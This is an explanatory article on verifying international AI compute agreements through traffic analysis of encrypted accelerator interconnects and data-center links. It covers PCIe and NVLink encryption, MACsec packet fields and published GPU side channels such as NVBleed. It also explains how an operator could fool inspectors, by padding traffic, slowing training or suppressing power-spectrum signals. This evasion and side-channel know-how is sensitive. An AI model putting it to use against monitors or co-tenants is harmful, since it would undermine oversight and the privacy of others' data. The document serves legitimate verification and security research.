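# Traffic analysis of encrypted accelerator interconnects and data-center links

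## Why would an inspector study traffic that cannot be read?

Traffic analysis means working out what a communication is about without reading it, using metadata such as the size, timing, direction and addresses of its messages. Armies did this to enemy radio long before anyone did it to computers. Applying it to AI data centers is newer and so far mostly hypothetical. These data centers are full of accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic for AI, such as NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. A large model needs thousands of them at once, and they exchange data constantly. If governments ever agreed to limit what such chips may do, somebody would have to check, and those exchanges are among the few traces of a computation that an outsider can observe without going into the machines.

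The data center's operator has to show that it complies, and the inspector checks. Writers on verification call them the "prover" and the "verifier". Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, work through a representative rule that bans training runs above an agreed amount of computation. Training sets a model's billions of numerical weights by running data through it. The rule allows inference, which is using the finished model to answer questions. Both happen on the same chips in the same buildings, so the inspector has to tell apart two activities that look alike from outside the building.

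The inspector and the operator don't trust each other. Scher and Thiergart assume an operator with a state's resources, able to break one forbidden job into many innocent-looking ones. The operator, in turn, worries that a device an inspector attaches to its network might copy out the models it is there to check. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, in which states believe that the openness that would prove their compliance also makes them less secure. Metadata reveals less than the contents of the traffic, so an operator that will never open its models to a rival may still let an inspector count its bytes.

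### The links of an AI data center

An AI data center has several networks with very different speeds. The table lists them roughly from innermost to outermost. A byte (B) is eight bits (b), and a terabyte (TB) is a thousand gigabytes (GB).

| Link | What it joins | Current bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe | A server's main processor to its GPUs and other cards | 256 GB/s (version 6.0), 512 GB/s (version 7.0) |
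| Scale-up link, such as NVLink | Accelerators in one server, rack or pod | 3 TB/s per GPU |
| Scale-out network | Servers and racks in one cluster | 0.45 TB/s per GPU |
| Storage network | Servers to the disks that hold data and saved models | About 100 GB/s peak per network processor |
| Outside link | The data center to its users and staff | Under 1 Gb/s in use for 256 GPUs serving a chatbot |
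| Inter-site link | One data center to another | Varies with the site |

The PCIe figures are for the usual sixteen-lane connection and come from insideHPC's *PCI-SIG Releases PCIe 6.0 Specification* (2022) and Converge Digest's *PCI-SIG Finalizes PCIe 7.0 Specification at 128.0 GT/s*. The scale-up and scale-out figures are NVIDIA's for the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs now in full production. The PCIe and scale-out figures add both directions together. In that rack, NVLink-C2C replaces PCIe as the connection between the main processor and the GPU. It runs at 1.8 TB/s, seven times the speed of PCIe 6.0 according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*.

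Google Cloud describes a "superpod" of 9,600 TPU 8t training chips connected by scale-up links, compared with NVIDIA's 72 GPUs in a rack. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* reports that a separate scale-out network joins up to 134,000 of those chips in one data center and more than a million across several sites. The chips reach storage over a third network, which Google Cloud calls Jupiter.

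The storage and outside figures are from the Substack author nacicankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, last updated in April 2026. The outside figure is worth following because it is so small. It starts from the throughput that the Chinese company DeepSeek published for its own chatbot service and scales that to 256 GPUs, which gives 385,000 tokens (word fragments) a second. At 250 bytes per token, that makes 96 MB/s, or 0.77 Gb/s. Nearly all of it is packaging: in the streaming format that the estimate assumes, the single word "Hello" travels inside 228 characters of labels. Per GPU the outside link carries about 0.4 MB/s, several million times less than NVLink could. (That sets actual use against capacity, on different generations of hardware, so only the order of magnitude counts.)

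A tap is a device that copies or otherwise observes the traffic on a link, and the fastest links are the hardest to tap. Longer links run over optical fiber, where a passive splitter can divert five or ten percent of the light to the inspector if the link has signal strength to spare. Scale-up links inside a rack mostly run over copper. nacicankaya explains that on copper, either a tap has to read the electrical signal and send it on again, or the switch maker has to build the copying into its chip. A tap between racks also misses whatever two GPUs in the same rack exchange.

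### How accelerators share the work

Engineers divide a model's work in four main ways and usually combine them.

With data parallelism, each group of accelerators holds a complete copy of the model and trains on different examples. After every step, each group has its own gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives which way to adjust it, and the groups must average their lists before they continue. In Scher and Thiergart's example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, each list has 405 billion numbers at two bytes each, or about 810 GB. Every group of 128 GPUs sends and receives that much once every 6.2 seconds, which is 131 GB/s in each direction.

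The GPUs average their gradients with an all-reduce, which is a collective operation, an exchange in which every member of a group takes part according to a fixed pattern. Suppose four GPUs are in a ring and the first entries in their gradients are 1, 2, 3 and 4. After the all-reduce, all four hold the total, 10, in that place and the right total in every other place. Dividing by four gives the average. In a common method, each GPU cuts its gradient into four equal blocks. In each of the first three rounds, every GPU sends one block to its right-hand neighbor, which adds it to its own copy of that block. Each GPU then holds the finished total for a different block. In three more rounds, the GPUs pass the finished blocks along until everyone has all of them.

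By then each GPU has sent six blocks, one and a half times the size of its gradient. For N GPUs the multiple is 2(N − 1)/N, which approaches two as N grows. Scher and Thiergart's 131 GB/s assumes a scheme that sends less data, in which a central server adds the gradients and each group sends its own only once, so it is a low estimate for ordinary uncompressed training. Whatever values the gradients held, someone watching the ring from outside would count 24 messages of equal size, sent four at a time, with each GPU always sending to the same neighbor, and would see the same pattern at the next training step.

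Tensor parallelism splits each layer of a model across GPUs, which have to combine their partial results within every layer. Only the fastest links can sustain that traffic. Pipeline parallelism assigns whole layers to different groups of GPUs. Each group passes the next one activations, which are the intermediate results for each token, and during training, gradients also travel back the other way. For Llama 3.1 405B, the activations are 16,384 numbers per token, or about 33 KB, at each boundary between groups.

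Expert parallelism is used for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The accelerators send each token to the chips that hold its experts and then collect the results. This exchange is an all-to-all, a collective operation in which every member sends different data to every other member.

Which link carries which traffic depends on the hardware. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (chuanli11, 2026) lists expert all-to-all and model parallelism (dividing one model among chips) among the work that benefits from NVLink inside the rack, while separate network cards handle traffic between racks. Lambda, a cloud company that offers these racks, advertises that expert routing stays within NVLink. Data and pipeline parallelism tolerate slower links better, so they are the usual candidates for the scale-out network. Companies size that network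 with training in mind. Google based its scale-out bandwidth targets on the parallelism requirements of trillion-parameter training, according to *Our eighth generation TPUs*.

Copies of a model that only answer questions have no gradients to average, and this is the difference from training that an inspector would most like to use. The other three forms of parallelism also appear in inference. DeepSeek ran its chatbot on units of 4 servers for reading prompts and 18 servers for writing answers, so a service that the rule permits also sent model-parallel traffic between servers. If that service moved to racks of 72 GPUs, much of this traffic would travel over NVLink inside the rack instead. An inspector therefore can't conclude from heavy traffic between servers that a model is being trained, and may not be able to rule out training when traffic is light.

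### What encryption hides, and what it leaves

Encryption hides a message's content from anyone without the key, but the message itself can still be observed. An encrypted block of gradients is about the same size as an unencrypted one and leaves at about the same time. Something along the route must also be able to work out its destination so that it reaches the right machine. How much else stays readable depends on the encryption used on the GPU link or the network, and an operator can also mask true sizes and timing with dummy data, called padding.

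Whether the signal that remains after encryption is useful to an inspector depends on three things that people often conflate: whether it is visible, whether it is informative, and whether the inspector can trust it.

An inspector's view of the traffic depends on where the taps are as well as on encryption. Google's pods hold more than 9,000 chips each, and nacicankaya notes that if only the links between pods are tapped, an entire frontier training run could finish without crossing a tap. The inspector would miss that run even if its traffic were unencrypted.

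Traffic is informative to an inspector if it differs between what the rule forbids and what it allows. Scher and Thiergart consider traffic inside a server a poor signal, because training and inference both split models across neighboring chips. The volume of traffic between groups of chips appears far more useful. They estimate that 128 GPUs doing inference need to take in only 85 KB/s of text, about 1.5 million times less than the gradients in their training example. The actual gap could be much smaller, because they count about two bytes per token, while nacicankaya estimates 250 with chatbot packaging. A legitimate inference service could therefore use over a hundred times the volume for the same text. Training methods that communicate less would also narrow the gap.

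Whether an inspector can trust a signal depends on how well it works once the operator knows it is being watched. Scher and Thiergart consider telling training from inference by how busy the chips are. They judge that an operator could defeat this by running its training less efficiently, at perhaps 20% extra cost, which a state can afford. Any proposal to rely on a traffic pattern faces the same objection. High accuracy on machines whose owners were cooperating is evidence that a signal is informative, but very little evidence that it would stay informative if an operator tried to disguise it.

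### Why operators encrypt

Operators who follow the rules also have good reasons to encrypt these links. Model weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy, and they cross the links whenever a server loads a model. Customers' prompts cross them too, and may contain medical records or company secrets. Harack and colleagues add a case that treaty negotiators can't avoid: militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for work they must keep secret whether or not it breaks any rule.

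A company that rents GPUs may not trust the staff of the data center that houses them. In confidential-computing mode, the hardware protects the company's data by keeping it encrypted outside the chip and hiding it even from the machine's owner. With ordinary encryption, the operator generally holds the keys, and nacicankaya points out that it could store them and hand them over after a session ends. In confidential-computing mode, the keys may never leave the hardware, so an operator that wanted to decrypt its old traffic for an inspector might be unable to.

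According to nacicankaya, most frontier AI computing in April 2026 still ran on unencrypted internal networks. NVIDIA was moving towards encryption throughout its platform, while Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and AMD's Instinct chips did not encrypt the links between accelerators. Most privacy-minded inference companies relied on operational promises, such as keeping no logs and erasing data immediately. An inspector could therefore reasonably ask an operator to leave some links unencrypted, though the operator could reasonably refuse. But treating encryption itself as suspicious would mean suspecting every customer who had turned on a security feature.

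### Proposals that read content, and proposals that do not

The more ambitious designs for network taps do require reading the content. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sketches taps that would log random samples of everything going into and out of the accelerators, including kernels, the small programs that GPUs run. Chips that both sides have vetted would then re-run samples and look for signs of undeclared work. The taps have to sample because, at these speeds, a single tap recording everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to confirm from such logs that a cluster ran only its declared code, and that the taps are useful only if the data is unencrypted or the operator shares the key.

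The design that nacicankaya favors keeps content from the inspector for longer. Its taps record packet headers, timestamps and a hash of each message, which is a short digest that changes if any part of the message does. The operator stores the messages. Later, the inspector picks some hashes, and the operator must feed the matching originals into a secure cluster that checks them against what the operator declared. The inspector never takes the data away, but the scheme still depends on somebody being able to produce readable originals.

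Scher and Thiergart propose two methods that don't require reading network traffic. The first caps bandwidth between groups of chips at a level low enough to impede training but high enough to let text through. In the second, the operator initially runs its usual permitted workloads while the inspector examines the code and records power draw, network activity and similar external measurements. The inspector then builds a classifier from these labeled examples and asks to see code again only if later readings drift from the approved pattern. Scher and Thiergart think this would be more robust than inferring what an unfamiliar data center is doing from outside, but they are unsure how stable such signatures would be over time, or how an inspector could know that the code shown was the code running.

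A few recent proposals measure power instead of network traffic. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a power meter on the whole facility. Training repeats the same step, which produces a spike at one frequency in the spectrum of the power draw, and the paper's model of inference has no such spike. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the current that feeds a single NVIDIA H200. These methods work whether or not the operator encrypts its traffic, but an operator can interfere with a power signal too. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* warns that if the power-delivery equipment suppresses a narrow band of frequencies near that of the training steps, the spike disappears and the rest of the spectrum looks normal.

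## What stays visible when a GPU encrypts its PCIe and NVLink traffic?

In confidential-computing mode, a customer's model runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor keeps encrypted. The owner of the physical machine still controls the host software running on it, so security researchers usually assume the attacker controls the host.

The host software belongs to the operator, not the inspector, and an operator that runs its own models already knows anything its host could leak. A leak from the host helps the inspector only if the operator passes the readings on or agrees to run the inspector's software, and the operator could falsify the readings in either case. The inspector would therefore prefer a tap on the wire, but most published leaks can't be observed from a tap, so it matters who observed each signal and from where.

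### One transfer, from start to finish

Before a program in a confidential virtual machine can copy model weights to an H100, a GPU from NVIDIA's Hopper generation, the virtual machine and the GPU need keys. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which driver software in the virtual machine and firmware on the GPU agree on a secret over an open line without an eavesdropper being able to compute it. The GPU also produces a signed report showing that it is genuine and runs approved firmware, and programs start only after the user's software has checked that report.

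Every session key derives from the shared secret. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) lists 44 keys, found by tracing NVIDIA's partly closed software on an H100. Of these, 32 belong to the GPU's eight copy engines, which move bulk data. Each engine has four keys, because ordinary programs and the operating system's kernel each use a separate key for each direction. The host never gets the keys, which disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets.

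The virtual machine encrypts the weights with AES-GCM, a standard cipher that also attaches a short tag so the receiver can detect any alteration. The encrypted data is exactly as long as the original, so the cipher doesn't hide a block's size. Each message uses a new value of a 96-bit counter, so the same weights sent twice look like two unrelated strings of bytes.

The GPU can't read the virtual machine's encrypted memory, so the virtual machine writes the encrypted weights to a staging buffer, or bounce buffer, a region of ordinary memory that the host and the GPU can also read. A copy engine fetches them over PCIe, checks the tag and decrypts them into a protected region of the GPU's memory, where the GPU computes on plain data. Results return by the same route. Gu and colleagues could only partly confirm this for user programs, because CUDA, NVIDIA's programming layer, is closed-source.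 They observed CUDA retrieving the keys and calling the encryption functions, and inferred the rest.

In this arrangement, the encryption covers the data but not the PCIe packets that carry it. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that PCIe bus analyzers, which sit between a processor and a card and record all traffic between them, are common in the industry. On an H100 in confidential mode, such an analyzer would record packets with readable headers and unreadable contents. The recording would show each packet's length, direction and time, and the address in the staging buffer that it came from or went to.

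### What the host can read

Gu and colleagues also looked for what the H100 leaves unprotected. Their server held eight H100s, but its software allowed only one GPU per virtual machine, so the experiments don't cover traffic between GPUs.

The clearest leak is in the commands that the driver sends to the GPU's control processor. The driver places each command in a queue in shared memory. It encrypts the command but leaves a readable header with a sequence number and a count of the queue slots that the command fills. When a command fills more than one slot, that count is enough to identify its type with high accuracy. The pointers to the next slot to read and write are also readable, so host software can follow the queue. A program can find the queue without inside knowledge because the table of the queue's memory addresses begins with the table's own address. The program scans memory page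 by page until it finds a page whose first entry is that page's address.

The team also found a leak in timing. Over the lifetime of one virtual machine, they logged 4,394 transfers between the driver and the control processor, 453 reads and 3,941 writes. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time because fixed overhead dominated, while transfers of 4,096 bytes took distinctly longer. An observer could therefore tell large transfers from small ones, but learn little else. These are also housekeeping transfers, since weights and prompts travel through the copy engines. The team measured the times with instrumented driver code. They infer that an outsider could recover them by watching the queue, but they did not demonstrate this attack.

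Some smaller leaks relate to when a job starts and stops. When a program frees GPU memory, the driver sends commands to wipe it. These commands are signed but not encrypted, so host software can see when a job releases its memory. Researchers also read the GPU's control registers from the host with confidential mode on. They found that 99.78 percent returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned nonzero values, and NVIDIA publishes no description of what each one means.

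The GPU has to fetch the queue headers over PCIe, so a bus analyzer could in principle record the same readable fields. Gu and colleagues read them from host memory and did not test whether a bus analyzer could capture them. They reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the headers, so an inspector could not count on this leak lasting as long as a treaty.

### What crosses PCIe during AI work

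In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a server with eight B200s, from the generation after Hopper, with confidential mode on and off. They studied speed and assumed the mode was secure, but several of their measurements show what an observer would see. While a GPU sent 8.25 GiB (about 8.9 GB) to the virtual machine, they counted 17,505 calls to the decryption function. That is about 517 KB per call, which matches the size of the staging buffer. A large transfer therefore appears as a series of half-megabyte pieces, and an observer who can count them can work out the total to within a fraction of a megabyte.

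Loading a model is the easiest event to notice. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 GB, or roughly 101 GB per GPU across eight GPUs. With encryption, Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s per GPU into the staging buffer in one test and 3.5 GB/s in another, compared with 51.6 GB/s without it. At those speeds, loading would take between 10 and 30 seconds instead of two, so encryption makes the burst of traffic longer but no harder to notice.

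After that, PCIe carries less traffic. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) report measurements from Tinfoil, a company that sells confidential inference. They explain that a model writing an answer moves only a few kilobytes per token over PCIe, and that the GPU sends the processor a small message after every step to identify the token it produced. In one of Asad and Grunseid's inference tests, a step lasted 6.8 milliseconds. In training, most of the data moves between GPUs, and one step of a 41-billion-parameter model took 15.8 seconds. Someone tapping PCIe might therefore distinguish the two by timing, since inference would produce small return messages more than a hundred times a second and training would produce nothing so regular. This is a guess based on two speed benchmarks, and neither team tried to classify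 workloads. Training software also reports back to the processor from time to time.

Ordinary optimization removes much of another potential signal, the number of commands. Each kernel launch, the command that starts one small GPU program, takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid simulated an inference step with about 181 launches, and it took 2.41 times as long with confidential mode on. When they recorded the whole step as a single CUDA graph, which the GPU replays on one command, the ratio fell to 1.04. Even an operator with nothing to hide will bundle its commands to save money, which leaves an observer far fewer to count.

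It is also unclear whether the readable queue headers expose launches at all. Asad and Grunseid report that every launch crosses the encrypted command channel to the GPU's control processor, in which case host software could count launches from the headers. Gu and colleagues place launches inside CUDA's closed code and list the protection of that path as unknown. Neither team tested whether the launch count leaks.

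Confidential mode also changes the route data takes between servers. Normally a network card can read a GPU's memory directly, a feature NVIDIA calls GPUDirect RDMA, but NVIDIA's release notes list it as incompatible with confidential computing (NVIDIA, 2025). In the route Asad and Grunseid describe, data instead goes from the GPU to its host processor, across the network to the other host processor, and then to the other GPU. Gradients bound for another server therefore pass through the staging buffer, where host software could add up their size. This route is slow, but probably still fast enough for large-scale training. The gradient traffic in Scher and Thiergart's example is about 1 GB/s per GPU, well below the 10 GB/s that Asad and Grunseid measured in their faster test. They did not measure traffic between servers, so the actual speed there could differ.

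### Encryption built into PCIe

PCIe's own encryption, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), runs in hardware at the two ends of a connection. A companion standard, TDISP, defines how a confidential virtual machine checks a device and gives it access to the machine's protected memory. Solomon (2023), in *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL*, describes TDISP as combining IDE with the existing method for sharing one device among several virtual machines. Once admitted, a GPU can read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly, without the staging buffer. Host software can then no longer see the encrypted pieces, and the wire becomes the main place to observe them.

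A PCIe packet has a header and, usually, a payload. The header gives the kind of packet (a read request, a write, a reply), the length of the data, an identifier for the sender and, for a memory request, the address. IDE encrypts the payload. It protects the header against tampering but leaves it readable, because switches need it to forward the packet. IDE also adds a short unencrypted prefix. According to Cadence, which sells tools for testing chip designs, the prefix identifies the packet's encrypted stream and the set of keys in use.

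How much a PCIe switch can read depends on the kind of stream. A link stream covers one hop between neighboring devices, so a switch in the middle decrypts each packet and encrypts it again. A selective stream stays encrypted as it passes through switches, which can read only the header and prefix of each packet. Traffic captured by a tap on the cable looks much the same for both kinds of stream.

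PCIe 6.0 added an option called partial header encryption. According to Design & Reuse's *Partial Header Encryption in Integrity and Data Encryption for PCIe* (2024), it is meant to prevent side-channel attacks, which exploit incidental information such as that in headers. It encrypts a few bytes of the address, along with the byte-enable fields, which mark the bytes a request concerns within the first and last four-byte words. Cadence lists exceptions in the older packet format. For example, the byte-enable fields stay unencrypted in requests that read and change a memory location in one operation.

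Partial header encryption leaves a packet's type and length visible. If a GPU sends a 256-byte write under plain IDE, a tap shows that it is a write, its length and its full address. With partial header encryption, the tap still shows a 256-byte write, but only its approximate destination. Someone trying to infer a model's structure from its memory layout would lose a good deal of information, while an inspector measuring traffic volume and timing would lose very little.

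Most of this is not yet deployed. Gu and colleagues report that with NVIDIA's 590 driver, both Hopper and Blackwell encrypted PCIe transfers only through staging buffers. They also report that Linux first supported PCIe link encryption in version 6.19, in February 2026. Intel and AMD have both specified the processor's side of the scheme. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the hardware and driver support their system would need was not yet shipping.

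### NVLink on Hopper, Blackwell and other chips

Whether traffic between GPUs in one server is readable depends on the GPU generation. Hopper's multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, assigns all eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them to a single virtual machine. It encrypts PCIe traffic but not NVLink traffic. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a respondent calls this a deliberate trade of security for speed and concedes that a physical attacker could read the data.

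That would be hard, according to the same reply. NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker may not be able to get an analyzer for it. Inserting the probe would also require altering the circuit board, and the probe might disturb the signal enough to slow the link or corrupt data. A treaty inspector could perhaps get an analyzer from NVIDIA and wouldn't need to hide the probe, but the operator would still have to accept modified boards and any resulting errors.

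Blackwell GPUs have encryption hardware on their NVLink ports. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a mode with encrypted NVLink for up to eight GPUs, but NVIDIA's release notes from that month listed support for only one Blackwell GPU per virtual machine. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later reported that eight B200s worked with full NVLink encryption on the 590 driver. Both 2026 benchmarks used a newer driver.

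Encryption can also change how much traffic there is. According to Verma and Drean, NVLink switches can normally do the addition in an all-reduce, so each GPU sends its data only once. On Blackwell in confidential mode, the switches handle only encrypted data and can't add it, so the GPUs exchange data and do the addition themselves. If eight GPUs use a ring, each sends 1.75 times the data it contributes. The same job could therefore produce much more NVLink traffic with encryption, and an inspector could not compare its byte count with a reference from an unencrypted machine. Verma and Drean contrast this with Hopper, whose switches are inside the trusted zone. However, NVIDIA's release notes list the programming functions for in-switch addition as unsupported in Hopper's Protected PCIe mode too, so byte counts from Hopper may need the same care.

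It is harder to establish which parts of an NVLink packet stay unencrypted. A user in the forum thread on Blackwell could find no public documentation of the encryption, and the reply pointed to future release notes. A switch needs to know where to forward each packet, and there is no sign that the GPUs pad their messages, so direction, size and timing probably remain visible to the switch, and to a tap if anyone could attach one. This is an inference from how switched links work in general, and nobody has published a capture to confirm it.

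Benchmarks differ on how much NVLink encryption reduces performance. Asad and Grunseid found that it reduced raw bandwidth between GPUs by 11 to 18 percent. All-reduce bandwidth fell from 185 to 156 GB/s, about 16 percent, although their table lists 10 percent. Training on eight GPUs slowed by 10 to 13 percent in their main tests and by 24 percent in one that used 8-bit numbers. They attribute the entire training slowdown to encrypted exchanges. Verma and Drean measured larger training slowdowns, between 18 and 32 percent across Hopper and Blackwell. They also found that confidential mode added 10 to 15 microseconds to each small exchange between GPUs on Blackwell, and 9 to 13 microseconds on Hopper, where NVLink traffic is unencrypted.

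The Hopper comparison is a strong reason to doubt that encryption is the main cause of the delay on small messages. Verma and Drean attribute the delay to work that the GPU's closed firmware does before each exchange. Confidential mode therefore shifts the timing even on a link that it doesn't encrypt, so an inspector who wanted to recognize a workload by its timing would have to record the reference timings in the same mode. The overhead is low enough that an operator can easily justify turning encryption on.

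Neither benchmark used more than eight GPUs. NVLink connects 72 in a Vera Rubin rack, so much more of a job could stay on links that an inspector can't easily reach. On the Google, Amazon and AMD links that nacicankaya listed as unencrypted, a tap would show the contents as well as the metadata, but tapping them would involve much the same physical difficulties as tapping Hopper's links.

### Recognizing programs from NVLink traffic

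*NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) provides the best published evidence that NVLink traffic is informative. They ran a spy program on one GPU while a victim program used other GPUs connected by the same NVLink. The spy program belonged to a co-tenant, an ordinary user of the same machine with no special privileges.

The spy had two sources of information, congestion and the GPU's performance counters. To measure congestion, it repeatedly copied 256 bytes across the link and timed each copy. The copies took longer when the victim was also sending data, and even four bytes of competing traffic could add more than 10 percent to the copy time. The performance counters were meant to help programmers speed up their code. Some of these counters totaled the bytes that all users sent and received over the link, and could do so for each link separately.

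The victim ran one of 18 programs: eight molecular-dynamics benchmarks and ten neural networks in training, ranging from simple networks to the image classifier ResNet-50. The team recorded 50 traces of each program, trained standard classifiers on 80 percent of them and tested on the rest. Random guessing would be right about one time in 18. The reported F1 scores combine false and missed identifications. When the victim used two V100 GPUs on Google Cloud, the classifiers scored 96.77 percent using timing alone and 97.78 percent using timing and counters. With eight GPUs, those scores fell to 73.41 and 85.40 percent. On an older server with P100 GPUs, the eight-GPU scores were 82.27 and 90.91 percent.

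The counters even leaked information between virtual machines. The team split a four-GPU server into two virtual machines with two GPUs each, and ran the victim in one and the spy in the other. A link connected the two pairs of GPUs, but neither program sent anything over it. By reading counters on its own side, the spy identified which of 50 cartoon characters the victim was rendering, with an F1 score of 88.57 percent. In a related test inside one virtual machine, the team cut the sampling rate to one reading per second and still scored above 40 percent, compared with 2 percent for guessing. *Beyond the Bridge*, an earlier short paper by Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2024), plotted congestion traces for four of the molecular-dynamics programs and found them visibly different, but did not build a classifier.

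The counters record roughly what a tap on the link would, namely how many bytes went in which direction and when, so an inspector with a working NVLink tap could probably recognize programs recorded earlier. But the experiments did not test whether training a large model can be distinguished from serving one. Every test trace came from a program in the training set, the neural networks were tiny by current standards, and none of the victim programs were disguised. The GPUs are several generations old and did not encrypt the link.

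In confidential mode, a spy mostly loses the access needed to observe the links. NVIDIA disables the performance counters, and Hopper's Protected PCIe gives the whole server to a single virtual machine, so no other tenant shares the links. Encrypted traffic would still cause congestion, since it takes up bandwidth too. But to measure that congestion, an inspector would have to run its own program on the operator's GPUs and send traffic alongside the operator's job, which is a much bigger request than a passive tap.

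The table sets out who could observe each signal and how good the evidence is.

| Signal | Who can observe it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Size and timing of encrypted pieces in the staging buffer | Host software; probably a PCIe tap | Asad and Grunseid measured pieces of about 517 KB on a B200, from inside the virtual machine |
| Command-queue headers and pointers | Host software; possibly a PCIe tap | Gu and colleagues read them from host memory, one H100 per virtual machine |
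| Duration of control transfers | Host software, by inference | Gu and colleagues logged 4,394 transfers, which separated 4,096 bytes from 256 or fewer |
| Memory-wiping commands | Host software | Gu and colleagues found them signed but unencrypted on the H100 |
| Kind, length and part of the address of PCIe packets under IDE | PCIe switch or tap | The packet format; no test on AI workloads |
| Contents of NVLink traffic on Hopper | NVLink switch; a tap on the circuit board | NVIDIA documents the lack of encryption; no published capture |
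| Size, direction and timing of encrypted NVLink traffic on Blackwell | NVLink switch; a tap on the circuit board | Inference only; no published packet format or capture |
| NVLink congestion | Co-tenant on the same link | Zhang and colleagues scored 73 to 97 percent on 18 programs, on P100s and V100s without encryption |
| NVLink byte counters | Co-tenant, even from another virtual machine | Zhang and colleagues scored 85 to 98 percent with congestion timing added; full confidential mode disables the counters |

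## Which packet fields stay readable under MACsec, IPsec and PSP?

Data leaving the server crosses the scale-out network in packets, and the switches along the way need to read each packet's destination. MACsec encrypts almost everything on a cable, and the switch at the far end decrypts it. IPsec and PSP keep the contents encrypted from one machine to another but leave addresses readable throughout. An inspector tapping a cable would therefore get very different records depending on which scheme the operator chose.

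### One packet of gradient data

Suppose one server sends part of a gradient to another using RoCEv2, a protocol that lets a network card write directly into another machine's memory. Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations*, explain that RoCEv2 took its transport protocol almost unchanged from InfiniBand, an older kind of high-speed network, and put it inside packets that ordinary Ethernet networks can route. A large write takes many packets. One from the middle of a write has these parts, in order:

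| Part | Bytes | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Ethernet header | 14 | Hardware addresses of the sending and receiving ports; type of packet |
| IP header (version 4) | 20 | Addresses of the two machines; packet length; priority and congestion marks |
| UDP header | 8 | Port numbers, including 4791, which marks the packet as RoCEv2 |
| InfiniBand transport header | 12 | Type of operation; number of the receiving connection, or queue pair; packet sequence number |
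| Payload | 4,096 | 2,048 gradient values at two bytes each |
| Checksums | 8 | Two values for detecting transmission errors |

The whole packet is 4,158 bytes long, and a full gradient for Llama 3.1 405B would fill about 198 million such packets. The first packet of each write has another 16 bytes of header containing the target memory address, a key that authorizes the write, and the length of the entire write. Without encryption, an inspector could read from the headers alone which machines were exchanging data, over which connection, and how long each message was.

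InfiniBand has no encryption of its own. It relies on keys, such as the one in that first packet, that work like passwords but are sent unencrypted. On a pure InfiniBand network, short local identifiers replace IP addresses. Management software assigns them, and an inspector would need its table to match each identifier to a machine.

### MACsec: the cable and the switch

The IEEE standard 802.1AE defines MACsec, which encrypts a packet as it leaves one port and decrypts it as it arrives at the next. The two hardware addresses at the front stay readable. A security tag follows them and takes 8 bytes, or 16 if it includes an identifier for the sender. The data after the tag is encrypted, including the field that identifies the contents as an IP packet. A 16-byte check value follows the encrypted data and lets the receiver detect changes to the addresses, the tag or the contents. MACsec adds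 24 or 32 bytes to the gradient packet, bringing it to 4,182 or 4,190 bytes.

The tag begins with a code that marks the packet as MACsec. Its flags show which key is in use and whether the sender encrypted the contents or only authenticated them. The tag also has a packet number, which goes up by one with each packet.

The packet number could help an inspector who can't watch every link all the time. nacicankaya proposes fitting optical splitters to every scale-out link and connecting the recording equipment to one randomly chosen fiber out of 256 at a time. If a fiber's packet number is 1,000,000 at one visit and 9,000,000 at the next, the inspector can tell that the sender used eight million numbers in between without having recorded those packets.

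The visits would have to be frequent, though. An 800 Gb/s link full of packets like this one carries about 24 million of them a second. The tag holds only 32 bits of the packet number, so the visible part restarts from zero every three minutes. Changing the key also restarts it. The operator's equipment assigns the numbers, so it could skip some to make a link look busier than it was. Making a link look quieter would be harder, because reusing a number with the same key weakens the cipher, and a receiver that checks for replayed packets would normally reject the repeat.

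On a routed network, the hardware addresses change at every switch, so they identify only the ports at the two ends of the tapped cable. The inspector already knew those from attaching the tap. If the cable runs from a server to its first switch, the inspector knows which server sent each packet but not where the packet is going. On a cable between two switches, the inspector doesn't know the sending server or the destination.

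The switches at either end can read all of it. Each one decrypts the whole packet, including the gradient, looks up the destination's IP address, and encrypts the packet again with the key for the next cable. Hop-by-hop encryption therefore hides very little from whoever controls the switches, and the switches can produce flow records that list the real source and destination of every exchange. But the switches, like a server's host software, belong to the operator, which could falsify the records.

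A tap on the cable is less informative but easier to trust. nacicankaya argues that a wire's physical location gives more robust assurance than addresses in packet headers. If only one cable joins two halves of a cluster, all network traffic between them has to cross it, whatever the encrypted headers contain.

MACsec can also start encrypting 30 or 50 bytes later than usual. Thirty bytes is exactly the length of the packet-type field, an IPv4 header and a UDP header combined, and 50 bytes is the length with an IPv6 header instead of IPv4. With this option on, someone tapping the cable can read both machines' addresses and port numbers, while the InfiniBand header and the gradient stay encrypted.

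### IPsec: from machine to machine, or site to site

IPsec encrypts IP packets, and switches can forward the encrypted packets without a key, so the encryption is end-to-end if the two communicating servers run IPsec themselves. IPsec encrypts using the Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP), which the internet standard RFC 4303 specifies and which has two modes.

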